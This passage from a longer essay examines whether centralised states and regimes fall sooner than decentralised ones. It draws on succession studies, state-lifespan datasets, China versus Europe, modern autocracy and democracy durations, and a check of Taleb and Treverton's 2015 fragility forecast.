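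Failed successions hurt many people besides the king. Jørgen Møller, a co-author of that study, writes in OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) that a monarch's death commonly brought a period of insecurity, with civil and foreign wars, until a new ruler was established. This resembles the transition risk *c* in the earlier model, except that nobody in 1700 had weapons that could threaten humanity.

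Succession is the best-documented weakness of centralised power, but the European record also undermines its use as an argument against centralisation. Of the 19 states in the sample that practised primogeniture throughout, ten survived to the end of the period. Foreign enemies conquered only one of the others, the Kingdom of Mallorca, and the rest merged peacefully with other states. All 11 states that kept to election or agnatic seniority lost their independence, nine of them by conquest. Kingdoms that handled succession badly tended to give way to kingdoms that handled it well, which made centralised rule sturdier.

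The advantage took time to appear. Kokkonen and Sundell, who call their evidence on state survival tentative, found that primogeniture at first made foreign enemies more likely to remove a king, and that this reversed only after two or three hundred years. This is probably partly because primogeniture sometimes puts a child or a fool on the throne. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* also notes that the other systems more reliably produced adults ready for battle. Modern autocracies rarely have a formal law of inheritance, but a ruling party can do a similar job. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, for example, managed a series of peaceful successions.

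It is unclear whether sharing power also made kings safer. Monarchs in states with parliaments faced about half the risk that other monarchs did, which would fit Cannon's argument. But the difference disappeared when Kokkonen and Sundell compared periods within the same state, so parliaments may have been more common in places that were stable for other reasons.

### Rot

All of these difficulties arise in a world of many states, but a power with no rivals might face another. In *Will World Government Rot?* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson asks whether global governance would gradually lose the ability to adapt. He argues from smaller systems. As programmers add features to large software systems, they tend to tangle together parts that used to be separate, which makes each further change harder. They can tidy the structure for a while, but they almost always end up replacing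 the program with a new one. Laws also accumulate and become entangled, until someone like the emperor Justinian has them simplified. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and industries dominated by very few firms innovate less.

Other systems seem to improve with age. Life on Earth has accumulated innovations and spread into new environments, although individual organisms decay and die. Industries with many diverse suppliers keep innovating even as particular firms stagnate. Hanson suspects that competition may explain the difference, and worries that politicians without foreign rivals would be freer to fight over the spoils and entrench themselves. He leaves open whether global governance is more like a single firm or a whole industry, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot.

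The analogies leave much room for doubt. A world government could preserve competition among its provinces, as a large company can among its divisions. Hanson himself allows, in *Dangers of Competent Governance* on Overcoming Bias, that better methods of governing could make some societies much more adaptive, while others would use them to pursue harmful goals more efficiently. He suggests that weak governments in the past may have done some good by accident, because they left so much to competition.

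Rot also needn't bring a centralised power to an end. Hanson cites research finding that firms' growth slows as they age, but their death rate does not seem to change. Old software disappears because programmers outside it decide to replace it, but a world government would have nobody outside it to do this. It might become steadily worse at everything except staying in office, in which case rot would increase the harm it did each year without raising its hazard rate.

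### One mistake, made everywhere

In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to replace mixed woodland with neat stands of a single species, such as Norway spruce. The owners made good profits for about a century. But removing the undergrowth and dead wood had impoverished the soil, and trees of the same age and species were vulnerable to the same threats. DeLong, retelling Scott's account, describes storms in which the trees knocked one another over, and pests that had an endless supply of their favourite food.

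A single government can fail because it applies its errors to everyone at once. Nassim Taleb and Gregory Treverton list concentrated decision-making among the things that make countries fragile. Suppose one centre governs everyone and has a 5% chance of disaster per decade, and is then replaced by five independent centres of equal size, each with the same 5% chance. If failures stay local, the chance that all five fail in the same decade is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. But if any one failure spreads to all the others, the chance of general disaster is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, because everyone escapes only when none of the five fails.

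| Per decade | At least one centre fails | Disaster reaches everyone | Average share of people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One centre | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Five centres, failures stay local | 23% | 3 in 10 million | 5% |
| Five centres, any failure spreads | 23% | 23% | 23% |

The effect of decentralisation depends on whether failures stay local and independent. If they do, decentralisation spreads the same average harm across more, smaller disasters. On average, one person in twenty suffers a disaster each decade under either system, but with decentralised power each disaster leaves four-fifths of the people able to send help, take in refugees and learn from the mistake.

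This matters far more for irrecoverable harm than for the recoverable kind. Five centres could each be much worse governed than the single one and still be safer in this respect. Each would need a 55% chance of failure per decade before the chance of all five failing together reached 5%. (The average share of people affected would then be 55%, so nobody should aim for this.)

The advantage is easy to lose, though. Five centres are more dangerous than one if each failure has more than about a 20% chance of spreading to all the other centres. Some failures, such as a granary fire, may stay within one town, but an engineered disease released by one country could reach everyone.

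Centres can also fail together without anything spreading between them, for example if all five buy the same faulty seed. Even a 0.1% chance per decade of a shared error like that would be about 3,000 times as large as the 3 in 10 million in the table. The table's figure should be treated as a lower limit that real governments will never reach, because they constantly copy one another.

Whoever captures a single seat of power gets the whole apparatus, as the French revolutionaries got the king's. Someone who wanted to rule all five centres would have to capture each in turn, with the remaining ones on their guard. But a single centre can concentrate its guards in one place, and a small state may be easier to seize than a large one, so the single centre and each of the five need not be equally likely to be captured. A usurper usually keeps the centre he has captured, so the risk of capture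 makes the ruler less secure but does little to decentralise power.

### What history should show

These explanations lead to different predictions. If ignorance of local conditions ends regimes, centralised ones should do worst when conditions change quickly, and economic failure should come before political failure. The collective farms suggest that the gap between the two can be very long. If fear is the main cause, regimes should fall suddenly, surprising their opponents as well as their rulers, and moderate repression should be the most dangerous to the regime.

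Trouble over succession should cluster around the old age and death of rulers. Regimes with a settled way of choosing the next ruler, whether by birth or through a party, should outlast those that depend on one man. If the argument about common mistakes is right, one large centralised state should have fewer but bigger disasters than a group of small independent states covering the same territory.

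If rot ends regimes, their hazard rate should rise with age. This is hard to test because brittle regimes fall early, as in Ord's account, which lowers the average rate among those that remain. The average could therefore stay flat even if every regime were getting weaker, and a rise would be fairly strong evidence of ageing.

Most of these mechanisms bear on *h*, the rate at which regimes end, much more than on *q*, the chance that a centralised successor follows. An impatient heir or a disloyal general, for example, wants to take over the central power, not disperse it. The critic's best reason to expect a less centralised successor comes from Hayek and Hanson. If decentralised societies use knowledge better and adapt faster, they may outcompete their centralised neighbours or be copied by them, though this requires both kinds of society to exist side by side.

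## Did centralised states and empires fall sooner?

Historians can date the beginning and end of several hundred premodern states, at least roughly. In principle, someone could use these dates to compare how long more and less centralised states lasted. Most researchers who have analysed the dates have instead studied whether a state becomes more likely to end as it gets older.

### Do states age?

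In 2023 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues tested this on 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers apply to patients, to compare the number of states that ended at each age with the number that had lasted that long. For example, if 300 states reach the age of 50 and 30 of them end before 100, the risk over those fifty years is 10%. If 120 states reach the age of 200 and 24 of them end before 250, the risk is 20%, even though fewer states ended.

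The risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, wrote in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that they found the same pattern in a separate collection of 291 states and similar polities. It persisted when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. A person's risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, so very few people live past a hundred. States seem to stop getting frailer, so a few can last far longer than the rest.

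Hanson's idea of rot would predict this rising hazard rate, but the researchers don't know its cause. They suggest growing inequality, conflict within the elite, institutions that extract too much from the population, increasing complexity and damage to the environment. One of them, the archaeologist Tim Kohler, thinks droughts and other catastrophes are often only triggers, and that a society's internal condition determines whether they bring it down.

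Kemp also cites evidence that some ageing societies recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts shortly before they collapsed. The evidence comes from the first farmers of Neolithic Europe and from the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest, which had crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Neither group had anything like an imperial government, so if the same process weakened both these societies and the empires, centralisation can't be the whole explanation.

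Other researchers have found no ageing. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, fitted the durations of about forty ancient empires to an exponential distribution, the pattern a constant hazard rate produces. The average duration was about 220 years, which implies a hazard rate of roughly 0.45% a year.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires and got a similar result. If the hazard rate is constant, the standard deviation of the durations should equal their average, and the median should be about 69% of the average. The durations averaged 298 years, with a standard deviation of 310 and a median of 210, which is close to the prediction. On these figures, an empire of any age has a 71% chance of lasting another century.

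Forty empires are probably too few to detect a modest change in risk. Ciliberti's sample is larger, but as he says, failing to find a departure from a constant rate doesn't prove that the rate is constant. He also took the average for his theoretical curve from the data he compared it with, which makes a good fit easier to get.

The rise is also open to doubt. Kemp, who built the list of 324 states, included a state only if its institutions could function without the ruler's charisma. That tends to leave out conquerors' realms that fell apart when the conqueror died. States that lasted only a few years are also less likely to have left records. Because the list misses these early endings, young states may look safer than they were. The later levelling-off could be the effect Ord describes, in which the frailest states end first and the sturdier ones remain.

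### No comparison group

None of these researchers compared centralised states with decentralised ones, so their results cannot show whether centralised states fall sooner. Similarly, the ages at which smokers died would not show that smoking is dangerous without the ages at which non-smokers died.

The lists contain few decentralised polities to compare with the centralised ones. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) describes the full version of Kemp's list, which covers more than 440 states. He defines a state as a set of *centralised* institutions that take resources from the people of a territory by force and impose rules on them. He excludes city-states. He also excludes 30 other polities, including the Venetian Empire and the Papal States, because their dates are too uncertain or they might not qualify as states. Ciliberti counts a polity as an empire only if it rules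 over subordinate ones, and excludes federations because their members are supposed to be equal.

It is also hard to say what ended. Kemp's list mostly follows historians' existing dates, and an ending can be a full collapse of government and society, a coup that brings in a new dynasty, or a basic change in the form of government. Rome's change from republic to empire counts as an ending. Under the republic, two consuls shared the highest office for a year at a time, and either could block the other. Augustus replaced this with the lasting supremacy of one man. The list therefore counts both gains and losses of centralised power as the end of a state.

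A stricter version of the list counts a state as ended only if it lost its independence for more than 25 years. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the data, advises using all the versions. But even the strict version does not distinguish between republics and despotisms that were conquered.

The closest evidence compares states by size. Kilian (2025), in *The Cost of Greatness*, a review of Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse*, quotes Kemp's finding that states have lasted 326 years on average, but empires of more than a million square kilometres only 155. If the risk of collapse stayed constant over time, it would be about twice as high for these large empires. This gives some support to the view that centralised power is fragile, because governing a huge area from one capital probably strains a centralised government more than governing a small country does. But size is not the same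 as centralisation. Many of the largest empires grew by rapid conquest, and may have fallen because they had no time to build institutions or because they had made so many enemies.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates early states in the Old World and suggests another reason why larger states might not last longer. In the model, a growing elite eventually runs out of positions to fill, and its members begin to fight one another. This infighting brought down about 30% of the simulated states, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. But the largest empires all fell to internal crisis, because few rivals could successfully invade them.

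This partly answers the suggestion that a world government might last because it would have no foreign enemies. In the simulation, very large states collapsed from an internal crisis even without invaders. But this is weak evidence, because the crisis was built into the simulation from the start.

*Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models factions choosing between obedience and a costly rebellion. In the model, a state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful, because the inequality between factions has grown so large that a little discontent can start a sudden collapse. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data, so they tested the model by varying its assumptions.

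### One empire or many kingdoms

*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) makes a more direct comparison, between China proper and western Europe, two farming regions of similar size. Between AD 0 and 1800, a single authority ruled China for 1,008 years, or 56% of the time. After Rome fell, no empire held a large part of Europe together for more than a few decades. Europe had 37 states in AD 600 and 114 in 1300.

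Ko and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the outside threats each region faced. China's worst threat came from one direction, the grasslands to the north, where nomads bred strong horses and could retreat out of reach after a defeat. Europe faced smaller threats from Scandinavia, Central Asia, the Middle East and North Africa.

Their model places the states of a region along a line. In a simple example, ten provinces lie in a row, and each can raise 10 units of tax for defence. Keeping out the nomads at one end costs 60 units. An independent state made of the two nearest provinces can raise only 20, so it falls, and then its neighbour has the same problem. An empire of all ten provinces can raise 100 and hold the frontier. But if there are many smaller threats in different places, each costing 10 units to stop, small states can deal with their own, and a distant capital might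 respond more slowly.

Ko and colleagues tested this by comparing nomadic attacks with political unity in China over time. In the long run, each additional attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point higher probability of unification. China suffered about 2.5 attacks per decade on average, which would account for 16 to 21 points. Steppe nomads often attacked in response to cold or drought, so Chinese unity is unlikely to have caused the attacks.

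Unified China had lower taxes than Europe and avoided wasteful wars among its own regions, so its population grew faster in peacetime. But it was more exposed to occasional disasters when its defences failed. China had fewer wars than Europe, yet before 1750 it had five with estimated death tolls above five million, against two in Europe. The worst, including the An Lushan rebellion of 755 to 763, the Mongol invasions and the Manchu conquest of the seventeenth century, involved the collapse or near-collapse of a whole empire. Most of the victims died of disease and hunger rather than in battle.

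Ko and colleagues concede that the death tolls are highly speculative, and only the order of magnitude matters to their argument. Even so, the contrast fits the earlier prediction that one large centralised state would have fewer but bigger disasters. It also fits the part of the model in which the fall of a regime is itself dangerous.

Political division did not protect Europeans from plague or devastating war. The Black Death crossed borders easily and killed perhaps a third of Europeans or more between 1347 and 1351. The one European war that matched China's worst, the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648, was fought mostly in the Holy Roman Empire, the most politically divided part of the continent.

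Europe as a whole was mostly fragmented rather than decentralised, because its kings were rivals who obeyed few common rules, and some of them had great power at home. Ko and colleagues therefore provide evidence that having several independent states limits how far a collapse spreads, but not that a decentralised state lasts longer than a centralised one.

This argument also implies that simply comparing lifespans would be biased against centralised states. If people build empires where attacks are most dangerous, empires will fall often even if centralisation helps them survive. Similarly, hospital patients die more often than people at home because they are sicker to begin with.

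### Safer rulers and weaker states

Rulers are easier to compare than states because there have been many more of them. In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (2013), the political scientist Lisa Blaydes and the economist Eric Chaney compared how long rulers stayed in power in western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. Rulers in the two regions lasted for similar lengths of time in the eighth century, but over the following centuries Christian kings began to stay in power longer than Muslim sultans.

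Blaydes and Chaney think this was because European kings relied on feudal lords for soldiers, so the lords could bargain with them and limit what they did. Many sultans instead bought slave soldiers, called mamluks, from outside the Muslim world, so they needed local notables less. But such a ruler may come to depend on his soldiers instead. Between 861 and 870, the Abbasid caliphs' Turkish soldiers killed or deposed four caliphs.

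Rulers who had to meet other people's conditions were safer, which seems to support Cannon, but primogeniture was spreading in Europe during the same centuries and may explain the difference instead. When Kokkonen and Sundell compared different periods within the same European state, primogeniture still protected kings, but parliaments did not. The two regions also differed in religion, geography and royal marriage, and a comparison of two regions cannot separate all these causes.

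Chinese emperors seem to have been less safe when the state was stronger. Yuhua Wang argues in *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China* (2022) that an elite united enough to build a strong state is also united enough to overthrow the emperor, a problem he calls the sovereign's dilemma. Under the Tang dynasty (618 to 907), great families from across the country lived in the capitals and married one another. They wanted a strong central government to protect their scattered interests, and they could easily conspire. Rebels killed many of them in the 880s.

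From the Song dynasty (960 to 1279) onwards, elite families increasingly married locally and focused on their own districts. They had less need for an expensive central state and were less able to act together against the emperor. Wang reconstructed these family ties partly from epitaphs, and compared them with records of taxation and of how emperors lost power. He found that later emperors were safer from elites, but the state became weaker. By the mid-nineteenth century, the Qing court needed militias raised by local notables to defeat the Taiping rebels. Provinces where these notables had gained power broke away in the revolution of 1911.

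Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, found that Chinese emperors' reigns followed the same constant-hazard pattern from 221 BC to 1911. The chance of a reign ending in a given year did not depend on how long it had already lasted, and half of all reigns ended within ten years. If so, the greater safety that Wang describes did not make reigns noticeably longer. Other causes, such as illness, may have ended more reigns instead, or a modest change may not show up in a single curve fitted to two thousand years.

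In Wang's account, the system that followed the Tang protected rulers but helped to bring down the state, because it left the Qing unable to defend itself. The Tang system looks more fragile only if fragility is measured by the number of emperors deposed. The account also doesn't show the usual link between concentrated power and fragility, since the strong Tang state depended on an elite that could act against the emperor.

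### Counting Germany the way people count China

Defenders of decentralised power often point to Venice, the Swiss Confederation and the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of German and neighbouring lands. All three lasted much longer than any of China's later dynasties.

| | Usual dates | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang dynasty | 618–907 | 289 years | Rebellion, then seizure of the throne by a general |
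| Ming dynasty | 1368–1644 | 276 years | Rebels took the capital; the Manchus conquered the country |
| Qing dynasty | 1644–1912 | 268 years | Revolution |
| Imperial rule in China | 221 BC–AD 1912 | 2,132 years, with long divisions | Revolution |
| Ottoman Empire | About 1299–1922 | About 620 years | Defeat in war, then abolition |
| Venice | Traditionally 697–1797 | 1,100 years | French invasion |
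| Holy Roman Empire | 962–1806 | 844 years | Dissolution under French pressure |
| Swiss Confederation | 1291–1798 | 507 years | French invasion |
| Dutch Republic | 1581–1795 | 214 years | French invasion |

But the comparison depends on counting the cases differently. Several families held the crown of the Holy Roman Empire. The Ottonians lost it in 1024, the Salians in 1125 and the Hohenstaufen in 1254. Historians still treat it as one empire that lasted until 1806, while they count each Chinese dynasty separately, and Ciliberti's data follow the same custom. Much of the Holy Roman Empire's advantage disappears if we count it by dynasty too. China's imperial institutions, taken as a single system, lasted more than twice as long as the Holy Roman Empire.

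The long Chinese figure slightly overstates the imperial system's durability, because China was divided for 44% of the period that Ko and colleagues studied. During those centuries, the country usually consisted of rival kingdoms, each with its own court and army. No single government ruled the whole country, but most people still lived under a centralised one, and someone eventually reunited the country. In the earlier model's terms, Chinese dynasties had a moderate hazard rate and a very high chance of a centralised successor.

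The long-lived states on the other side were not all clearly decentralised either. The Holy Roman Empire was, at least in its later centuries, when princes, bishops and free cities sat in a common assembly and took disputes to common courts. The Swiss cantons also met in an assembly and kept their own governments, though they fought several wars among themselves and ruled some districts as subjects. In Venice, nobles elected the doge, the head of state, and set up councils that could overrule him, but only this small hereditary class took part. Peasants in Venetian Crete had no more power to block the Venetian Senate's decisions than Egyptian peasants had to block the sultan's.

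The Ottoman Empire counts against the view that centralised states fall sooner, because a single dynasty ruled it for about six centuries, longer than the decentralised old Swiss Confederation lasted. The highly decentralised Dutch Republic lasted no longer than a typical Chinese dynasty. With so few cases, one can get almost any answer by choosing which to include.

The last column of the table is more informative. Within eleven years, France destroyed four polities with a combined age of about 2,700 years: the Dutch Republic, Venice, the old Swiss Confederation and the Holy Roman Empire. During that time, France itself went from the National Convention to the Directory, the Consulate and then Napoleon's empire, none of which lasted much more than ten years. These governments were fragile, but they had a strong central state behind them. The Swiss recovered their confederation, but Venice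 never regained its independence.

That is close to Cannon's worry, on a scale that humanity survived. France's governments fell quickly, but not quickly enough for the Venetians.

### Which came first, the attack or the division?

Late Rome shows how easily one can mistake the division of power, an effect of attack, for its cause. Between 235 and 284 the empire suffered invasions on several frontiers and many civil wars. In 260 the Persians captured the emperor Valerian, and a commander on the Rhine set up his own government in Gaul, which survived until 274. In 293 Diocletian shared the empire among four rulers so that an emperor could be near each threatened frontier. The division between east and west became permanent in 395, and the last western emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476.

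An article from FPRI, an American foreign-policy institute, argues that attacks at many scattered points can lead a state to decentralise. Sometimes the central government does this deliberately, as Diocletian did, and sometimes disaffected local leaders do it for themselves, as in Gaul. The division of power in Rome's last century may therefore have been a response to attacks rather than the reason Rome fell. A government that insists on providing all the security may leave the provinces defenceless when it can't reach them in time.

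If this is right, attacks caused both the division and the fall, and the division may have delayed the fall. In China, by contrast, attacks from the steppe encouraged unity. So simply comparing the lifespans of centralised and decentralised states could mislead in either direction, depending on where the attacks came from.

Rome's later history doesn't support the claim that centralised states fell sooner, either. The eastern half was among the most centralised and longest-lived states of medieval Europe. It kept an emperor, a capital and a professional bureaucracy, and lasted until 1453, apart from the years 1204 to 1261, when crusaders held Constantinople.

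### Peoples missing from the lists

States on these lists often grew by absorbing peoples who are not on them. When Rome conquered Gaul in the 50s BC, dozens of tribes lost their independence, but none of them would qualify for Kemp's list. The conquest appears only as a successful state gaining territory. The lists also omit many absorbed villages, clans and tribal alliances that had no written records or fixed borders.

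This makes decentralised power look sturdier than it was, because many of its failures go uncounted while famous survivors such as Venice remain in everyone's memory. The Achaean League, a federation of Greek cities refounded in 280 BC, is less often mentioned. Rome dissolved it in 146 BC. (Poland-Lithuania, which its neighbours divided up completely by 1795, is another case that admirers of long-lived republics tend to leave out.)

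But missing data can also bias the result in the other direction. Kemp's list omits Venice, one of the longest-lived polities in Europe. It also omits stateless peoples in mountains and forests, who often outlasted several of the empires that claimed to rule them. Nobody knows how large these two errors are, so one can't assume that they cancel out.

Kemp considers such peoples in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), which makes the broadest case that centralised power is fragile. He calls societies built on domination "Goliaths", after the biblical warrior who was huge and heavily armoured but vulnerable to a single stone. In Kilian's summary of his account, they arose where rulers could seize stored crops, monopolise the best weapons and keep people from leaving. Deserts around the Nile, for example, made it hard to leave Egypt. Inequality and struggles within the elite then made these societies prone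 to collapse.

Reviewers have mostly been sympathetic. Noema's *Humanity's Endgame* takes up the idea that autocracy and complexity make societies look stronger than they are. *The People's History of Collapse*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that inequality makes societies fragile and adds that democratic participation makes them more resilient. Kilian finds Kemp's arguments "generally persuasive", but thinks the book is valuable mainly for changing how readers see the greatness of their own societies, and not necessarily for the accuracy of every part of its analysis.

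Kemp's explanation is plausible, but his contrast between Goliaths and the egalitarian bands that came before them is uneven, because he compares the lifespans of individual states with the duration of a whole way of life. Foraging lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, but nobody knows how long any particular band lasted. An even comparison would treat living in states as a way of life too. States have existed for about five thousand years, and in that time they have taken over nearly all the land where foragers once lived. Kemp himself says that new Goliaths kept replacing fallen ones in the Middle East and China.

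At least until 1800, individual states kept falling, but centralised government spread. This is a serious difficulty for the view that decentralised power tends to win in the end. A critic could reply that five thousand years is a short time, or that modern democracies have begun to reverse the trend. Both may be true, but the premodern record cannot show either.

Kemp also takes a more positive view of collapse than Ko and colleagues do. He reports that people ate better and grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell, and that some collapses were fairly peaceful. His findings are compatible with the enormous death tolls in China, since collapses can differ greatly in their effects. Survivors may also eat better partly because the deaths of others leave them more land each.

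He suggests that a "deep collapse" today could discredit existing rulers, make wealth more equal and give democracy a better chance. Kilian replies that one can only hope it would not involve a nuclear exchange or a climate four to five degrees hotter, neither of which the Tang or the Romans could have caused.

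## How long do modern dictatorships last, and what replaces them?

Historians of early empires have few decentralised states to compare with the centralised ones, but political scientists who study the period since 1946 have better records and many democracies to compare with dictatorships.

Geddes and colleagues examined every independent country with more than a million people and found 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. By their definition, an autocratic regime begins when someone takes power without a reasonably fair and competitive election, when an elected government restricts competition in later elections, or when the army bans popular parties or dictates important policies. It ends when an outsider wins an election and takes office, when force brings in a government with different rules, or when the ruling group itself changes who can belong to it.

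Current or former officers governed Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, for example, but Geddes and colleagues count this period as three regimes. General Barrientos ruled with one faction of the army and several civilian groups until he died in 1969. A junta of senior commanders soon took over, and in 1971 the former colonel Hugo Banzer seized power for himself.

They classify regimes by whether a party, a royal family, the officer corps or one man controls policy, appointments and the security forces. Idi Amin of Uganda was a general, but they call his regime personalist because he excluded most of the army from decisions. In a military regime, as they define it, other officers can restrain the leader.

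### From lifespans to hazard rates

The 280 regimes governed for a total of 4,587 years, and 54 were still in power in 2010. The other 226 had ended, which gives a hazard rate of 4.9% a year. At that rate, half of all regimes would end within 14 years, which is the median duration Geddes and colleagues report. The 5% used for *h* in the earlier model is therefore about right for an average modern dictatorship.

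But the average covers large differences between types of regime. The first column below gives their estimates for military regimes and monarchies, and the other two show what each rate would imply if it stayed constant.

| | Chance of ending each year | Average duration | Chance of lasting 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchies | About 2% | 50 years | 67% |
| All autocratic regimes | 4.9% | 20 years | 37% |
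| Military regimes | About 13% | 8 years | 6% |

Military and personalist regimes, taken together, had a median duration of eight years. Regimes run by a dominant party lasted much longer. In an earlier classification from 1999, Geddes put the average at about 23 years for party regimes, 15 for personalist ones and 9 for military ones.

Monarchies lasted longer than military regimes, even though a junta's members can restrain one another and a king's relatives often can't restrain him. If concentrating power made a regime fragile, we would expect the reverse. Monarchies and party regimes, the two most durable types, also tend to have the lowest and second-lowest scores on Polity, a widely used scale of how democratic a government is.

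Personalist regimes fit the critic's view better because they concentrate power in one person and tend to be short-lived. How a regime handles succession may matter more than how many people share power, as the record of Europe's kings suggests.

The figure for monarchies is less certain than the others. There were only 19 of them, 12 of which fell, and Geddes and colleagues draw few conclusions from so small a group. Some had already ruled for generations when the count began in 1946, so the weakest monarchies had probably fallen before then.

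### Who removes a dictator?

Insiders have brought down far more modern dictators than popular uprisings have. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68%, in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed the remaining 16.

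A dictator has most to fear from his own officials and officers, who usually want to take over his power rather than disperse it. This helps explain why dictatorship so often continues after a dictator is gone.

A dictator's fate after losing power depends on the type of regime and on what replaces it. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist rulers who lost power faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of leaders in party regimes. When the whole regime fell, 60% of rulers avoided all three if a democracy replaced it, compared with 27% if another dictatorship did.

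Personalist rulers have good reason to hold on to power. More than 80% of their regimes ended through force, such as a coup, an uprising or an invasion, as did more than 60% of party regimes. Military regimes were more likely to negotiate their exit from power, probably because officers can return to an army that will protect them.

These findings somewhat support the suggestion that *r* and *h* could rise together, because personalist rulers may have little to lose from a desperate gamble. But the figures cover what happened to rulers after they fell, not how many of them took such gambles.

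### Democracies and income

*What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), by Adam Przeworski and three colleagues, used data from 1950 to 1990 to estimate how long democracies last at different income levels. In countries with an annual income below $1,000 per person, at 1985 prices, a democracy's expected lifespan was about 8.5 years. This rose to 16 years for incomes between $1,000 and $2,000, 33 years between $2,000 and $4,000, and 100 years between $4,000 and $6,000. No democracy fell in a country with an income above $6,055 per person, Argentina's level in the mid-1970s.

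These lifespans correspond to yearly hazard rates of about 12%, 6%, 3% and 1%. The poorest democracies therefore lasted about as long as military regimes, while those with incomes of $4,000 to $6,000 per person were about a fifth as likely to end in any year as an average dictatorship.

But the comparison is unfair to dictatorships, because a democracy can change its government many times and still count as the same democracy, while a dictatorship can count as having ended even when no democracy follows. Bolivia's counts as having ended this way in both 1969 and 1971. Counting each Chinese dynasty separately but the Holy Roman Empire as one state is unfair for the same reason.

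One can instead count unbroken periods of dictatorship, however many regimes they contain. Geddes and colleagues found that the median period lasted 28 years using Polity's scores and 23 years using another dataset. If the chance of a period ending is the same every year, those medians imply a chance of about 2.5% to 3% a year. By this fairer measure, dictatorship lasted longer than democracy in poor countries, about as long in countries with incomes of $2,000 to $4,000 per person, and less long in richer ones.

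Rich democracies may survive for reasons other than income. Countries that are good at settling conflicts peacefully, for example, may become both richer and more democratic. The survival of rich democracies also looks less certain now than it did in 1990. Hungary is far richer than Argentina was then, but *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes it as an electoral autocracy, a country whose multiparty elections are not free or fair enough for it to count as a democracy.

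Their report comes from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that collects assessments from several thousand experts. It counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, compared with 36 democracies fifty years earlier. Some countries are close to the dividing line, so the number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105. About 74% of the world's people live in one. (These numbers are not comparable with the 54 dictatorships that Geddes and colleagues counted in 2010, because V-Dem uses different criteria and includes smaller countries.)

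V-Dem's count of autocracies fell to a low of 82 in 2004 and has since risen to 92. Over the same period, the number of countries becoming less democratic overtook the number becoming more democratic. At the end of 2025, 44 countries were becoming less democratic and 18 more democratic. The idea that decentralised power is winning in the long run fits the years from 1975 to 2004 much better than the two decades since.

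### Taleb and Treverton's forecast

The average hazard rate is little help in identifying which regimes are likely to fall. Taleb and Treverton (2015) suggested a way to identify them in *The Calm Before the Storm*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Nassim Taleb is a former trader who writes about rare, extreme events, and Gregory Treverton then chaired the US National Intelligence Council. They argued that nobody can predict the shocks a country will face, but we can judge how well it would cope with them.

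"The Calm Before the Storm", a 2015 article by Nassim Nicholas Taleb and Gregory Treverton, lists five sources of fragility in a country: centralised government, an economy that depends on too few industries, heavy debt, too little political change, and no record of surviving a major shock. It argues that these risks compound, so a country with two of the weaknesses is more than twice as badly off as a country with one.

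Part of their case against centralisation is that shared mistakes replace many small local problems with a few disastrous national ones. They also thought it makes a coup easier. In 1967, a group of colonels was able to seize power in highly centralised Greece, while Italy, which had similar unrest, was safer because its political and economic centres were far apart.

In *Risk and Robustness*, a 2014 interview with Walter Kemp of the International Peace Institute, Taleb explains why he distrusts calm. Frequent small forest fires burn out and do little harm, but if someone puts out every one, the first to escape control can destroy the whole forest. Similarly, a government that suppresses every dispute may leave itself unprepared for a large one.

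Taleb and Treverton saw no sign of fragility in Italy, partly because it had gone through 14 prime ministerial terms in 25 years without much harm. They considered Lebanon robust because its civil war had left it decentralised, with power shared among its religious communities. The former Soviet states seemed relatively stable because they had recovered from the Soviet collapse.

They called Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Egypt and Venezuela fragile. Saudi Arabia was centralised, dependent on oil and politically static, and its Shiite minority lived where the oil was. Bahrain's government repressed the country's Shiite majority. Egypt had a centralised bureaucracy and had recovered only superficially from its revolution. Venezuela was centralised and dependent on oil, had seen little political change and had no record of surviving a huge shock.

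### What happened to the countries

| | Verdict in 2015 | Main shocks since | Did the regime survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Fragile | Collapse of the oil price | Yes, to the end of 2025 |
| Bahrain | Extremely fragile | Oil price, budget crisis | Yes, to the end of 2025 |
| Egypt | Fragile | Repeated currency crises | Yes, to the end of 2025 |
| Venezuela | Fragile | Economic collapse, mass emigration, US attack | Yes, to the end of 2025; US forces captured its president in January 2026 |
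| Italy | No signs of fragility | Pandemic, four changes of prime minister | Yes |
| Lebanon | Robust | Financial collapse, port explosion, war with Israel | Yes, but with enormous losses |
| Former Soviet states | Relatively stable | Russia's invasion of Ukraine, wars in the Caucasus, several revolts | Varied |
| Syria | Fragile, and already at war | Civil war | No, it fell in December 2024 |

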